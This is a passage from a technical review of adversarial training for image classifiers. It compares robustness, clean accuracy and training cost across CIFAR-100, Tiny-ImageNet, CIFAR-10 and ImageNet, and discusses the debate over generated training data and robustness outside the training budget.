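Some methods vary so much between seeds that their average accuracy is not close to that of any single run. ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce those numbers. By the same arithmetic, ELLE's other results suggest that the run near 3% scored about 47% under PGD-10 and 37% under 50-step PGD. Choosing weights by PGD-10 accuracy would not have revealed this failure.

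### CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet

The next table gives results on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has the same image format as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Pan and Yao used a PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | Time (seconds) | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
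| FGSM-Adv | 39.50% | 16.62% | 2,072 | 39.99% | 14.87% | 8,109 |
| Free-Adv | 48.98% | 21.76% | 1,981 | 36.06% | 13.51% | 8,293 |
| N-FGSM | 53.22% | 24.86% | 2,063 | 47.50% | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| GradAlign | 54.61% | 25.37% | 5,613 | 45.43% | 17.87% | 35,944 |
| FGSM-PGI | 56.61% | 26.29% | 2,657 | 47.89% | 19.55% | 11,200 |
| LIET | 50.47% | 26.64% | 2,344 | 44.80% | 19.88% | 11,463 |
| NuAT | 52.63% | 14.41% | 3,092 | 26.63% | 10.20% | 15,309 |
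| PGD-Adv | 59.11% | 21.44% | 6,724 | 51.37% | 17.04% | 28,575 |
| PGD-Adv, averaged weights | 57.62% | 26.90% | 7,015 | 48.07% | 19.77% | 28,573 |

LIET again came close to averaged PGD-Adv in robustness and matched it on Tiny-ImageNet, but its clean accuracy was 7.2 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI was the closest substitute for averaged PGD-Adv, staying within about a point of it on both measures in every comparison. However, it needed 18.6 gigabytes of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 for PGD-Adv.

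NuAT was the best single-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst on CIFAR-100, where its clean accuracy also varied by 14 points between seeds. Its penalty weight is sensitive to the dataset. GradAlign took longer to train than PGD-Adv on Tiny-ImageNet, so it lacks the speed advantage that would justify using it there.

Pan's guarded method is the first in this comparison to beat averaged PGD-Adv on CIFAR-100. It averaged 27.15% over four seeds, while averaged PGD-Adv scored 26.90% and took roughly twice as long to train. On Tiny-ImageNet, Pan's method scored 20.47% and averaged PGD-Adv 19.77%. On CIFAR-10, both scored about 50.5%. The CIFAR-100 lead is small and depends on Pan's tuning, while the PGD-Adv results came unchanged from the benchmark. With a nuclear-norm weight of 1.0 instead of 1.25, Pan's method scored 26.6% on CIFAR-100, below averaged PGD-Adv.

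A small network trained on one of these datasets with a good single-step method is only slightly less robust than one trained with an iterative method, and training takes less than half as long. The larger risk is choosing a method whose settings do not suit the dataset.

### How the leading classifiers are trained

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers score about 25 points higher under AutoAttack than any model in the benchmark. Their designers train them against a standard iterative attack, but use much larger networks, far longer training and millions of generated images.

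Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) trained a wide ResNet with ten-step TRADES on 500 million samples, using seven generated images for every real one. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (*MeanSparse*, 2024) added operators to trained networks to suppress small variations of internal features around their average. This raised the robust accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28% without further adversarial training.

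The best CIFAR-10 result of 2025 came from a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained it with ten-step TRADES for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch means 50,000 images, training at their reported speed would take about 43 hours on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

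*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) added a term to the same loss. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, and they compute useful image features in the process. The new term pulls the classifier's features for an adversarial image towards a frozen diffusion model's features for a slightly noisy copy of the original image. For a smaller vision transformer, this raised clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%.

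Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% on ImageNet, still the highest figure, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained first on small, captioned web images, using a loss that matches each attacked image to its caption, and then much more briefly on full-sized images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied four high-performing ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three-step PGD. The strongest was a Swin-L, another kind of transformer.

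The table compares these classifiers at the usual budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Source | Dataset | Network and approximate number of weights | Attack steps per update | Training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16, over 316 million | 10 (TRADES) | Mostly generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Amini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | The same network, modified after training | 10 (TRADES) | Mostly generated | 93.6% | 75.28% |
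| Wu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2, 300 million | 10 (TRADES) | CIFAR-10 plus 50 million generated | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Huang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2, 90 million | 10 (TRADES plus feature matching) | CIFAR-10 plus 50 million generated | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet | ViT-g/14, 1 billion | 2, then 3 | DataComp-1B, then ImageNet | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| Reznik and colleagues | ImageNet | Swin-L, 197 million | 3 | ImageNet | 79.7% | 62.3% |

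The Swin-L figures come from only 1,000 test images. On the public RobustBench ranking, which uses 5,000, Swin-L's AutoAttack accuracy is 59.56%, or 62.12% after the modification by Amini and colleagues.

Every classifier in the table belongs to Iter-Adv, but this does not establish that iterative examples account for their lead. Using a ten-step attack throughout, Wu and colleagues raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.3% to 72.5% by training their smaller transformer for 6,000 epochs instead of 2,000, and to 75.0% with the larger network and 10,000 epochs.

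Wang and colleagues varied the number of attack steps used to train a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. Using one, two or three steps in the long first stage, followed by three-step training, gave almost the same accuracy under 20-step PGD (52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%). One step gave the best clean accuracy and took half the computation of three.

The number of steps mattered somewhat more in the short final stage. A network trained with one step throughout scored 50.6% under PGD, 1.9 points less than one trained with three steps in the final stage, but its clean accuracy was two points higher. This one-step network would count as Single-Adv. The small budget of 4/255 probably helped it avoid collapse, since Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse on ImageNet at that budget. Wang and colleagues used one step in the first stage by default, but two for their record network.

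### Generated images and the test set

Training on generated images accounts for much of the progress in robustness on CIFAR-10. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without generated images reached 55.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. A slightly smaller network reached 63.4% with one million generated images and 67.3% with 20 million, though it also trained for longer.

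Pan and Yao ban such data from their benchmark. They argue that enough generated images blur the boundary between the training and test distributions, which may make robustness estimates too optimistic. Pan, Yao and two co-authors had raised this objection in a 2025 paper on whether similarity between generated and test images inflates RobustBench scores.

The opposing argument is based on where the generated images come from. Huang and colleagues note that the standard recipe trains its diffusion model without additional real data. The generator therefore learns from the CIFAR-10 training set, not the test images. Wu and colleagues count a closer match between the training and test distributions as a benefit of generated data.

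In their experiments, a ViT-B/2 trained only on generated images scored 73.6% under 40-step PGD, compared with 56.9% for one trained only on real CIFAR-10 images. Mixing in one real image for every nine generated ones gave 73.8%. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 71.7% under AutoAttack with a network trained without real images.

Researchers also disagree about why generated data help. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robustness improved when the generated images matched real ones more closely by a standard statistical measure. Huang and colleagues suspect that image quality may not be the main factor, since other researchers have found generated images easier to classify than real ones.

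Pan and Yao's objection is a convincing reason to exclude generated data when comparing training algorithms, but it is weaker evidence that the robustness is false. Adding more real photographs of the same kind would also bring the training data closer to the test set, and that would be legitimate. A generator that produced near-copies of test images would be a concern. Testing these networks on newly collected photographs would help determine whether the robustness is real.

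### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report clean accuracy without giving that of an ordinarily trained network for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained ones. The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points.

| Dataset and attack limit | Robust networks | Loss compared with the best ordinary network | Loss compared with the same or a similar design | Same design only |
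|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, total length 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best ordinary network exaggerates the effect of adversarial training. On ImageNet, that network is CoCa, which was trained on a huge collection of web images and scores 91.0%. The last column is a better guide, and its 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 equal the loss of accuracy that Mądry and colleagues measured when they trained one wide network both ways. But Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from other publications, so the training recipes differ. Some robust networks were also trained on extra data, which would make the loss look smaller than it is.

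On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks average 93.65% accuracy on clean images, 5.9 points below the best ordinary network. The gap for the ten most robust networks is larger on CIFAR-100, at 21.2 points, and on ImageNet, at 13.1 points.

Bunzel notes that the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the comparison leaves out the transformer of Wu and colleagues. That transformer classifies 95.76% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with the 95.34% Bunzel lists for an ordinary WideResNet-40-8. With enough data and computation, an adversarially trained network can therefore be more accurate on clean images than an older ordinary one, although it remains 3.7 points behind the best ordinary network.

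### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

At 8/255, attacks on the strongest CIFAR-10 networks sometimes change what the image shows, so the original label no longer fits. Bartoldson and colleagues showed the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best network to three members of their own team and to GPT-4. They judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was unrecognisable or the image seemed to show something else.

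The three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 images correctly. If they had labelled all the remaining attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.5%. Removing the invalid images raised the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small, and its participants knew the research, but it suggests that 100% is the wrong target for this test.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted formulas to results from training many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data. The formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and that reaching the human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Their record network needed more than 10²¹. The estimate covers only wide ResNets trained with 2024 methods, so a better design or algorithm could lower it.

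### Changes outside the training budget

The figures so far are for attacks within the budget used in training. Robustness falls quickly when attacks exceed that budget. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost about three quarters of its robust accuracy when the attack budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255.

Some attacks limit the total Euclidean length of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. A limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one pixel value by 0.5, about sixteen times the per-pixel budget of 8/255, if the other values stay the same. The best network of Huang and colleagues, trained only against per-pixel changes, scored 73.7% under this limit. A transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for this limit scored 86.1%.

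Making a classifier more robust to one kind of adversarial perturbation does not always make it more robust to another. A redesigned WideResNet gained 0.4 points against perturbations with a per-pixel limit but lost 1.1 points against those with a limit on overall length, in a comparison by Huang and colleagues. Their own feature-matching term improved robustness to both kinds.

Robustness from very large-scale training carries over better to kinds of perturbation not used in training. The record ImageNet network of Wang and colleagues was trained only against per-pixel changes of up to 4/255, yet its accuracy was 70.4% against changes of Euclidean length 2, close to its 71.0% at the training limit. Its accuracy fell to 46.7% when the limit applied to the total size of the pixel changes, which lets an attacker concentrate the changes on even fewer pixels.

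An attacker who can choose among several kinds of change does more damage than average robust accuracy suggests. In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robust accuracy for leading CIFAR-10 networks, in tests that included rotations and other spatial changes as well as several limits on pixel changes. Talluri also cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 study of 16 networks under nine attacks at 20 strengths each, which found that the networks did worse than random guessing in the worst case.

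Robustness to small changes also does not mean that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on pictures built around its own disagreements. An average of one half is unavoidable, because whenever two classifiers disagree, exactly one of them matches the person's choice between their labels.

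The results for 17 other robust classifiers, which were not used to make the pictures, are more informative. These classifiers agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.
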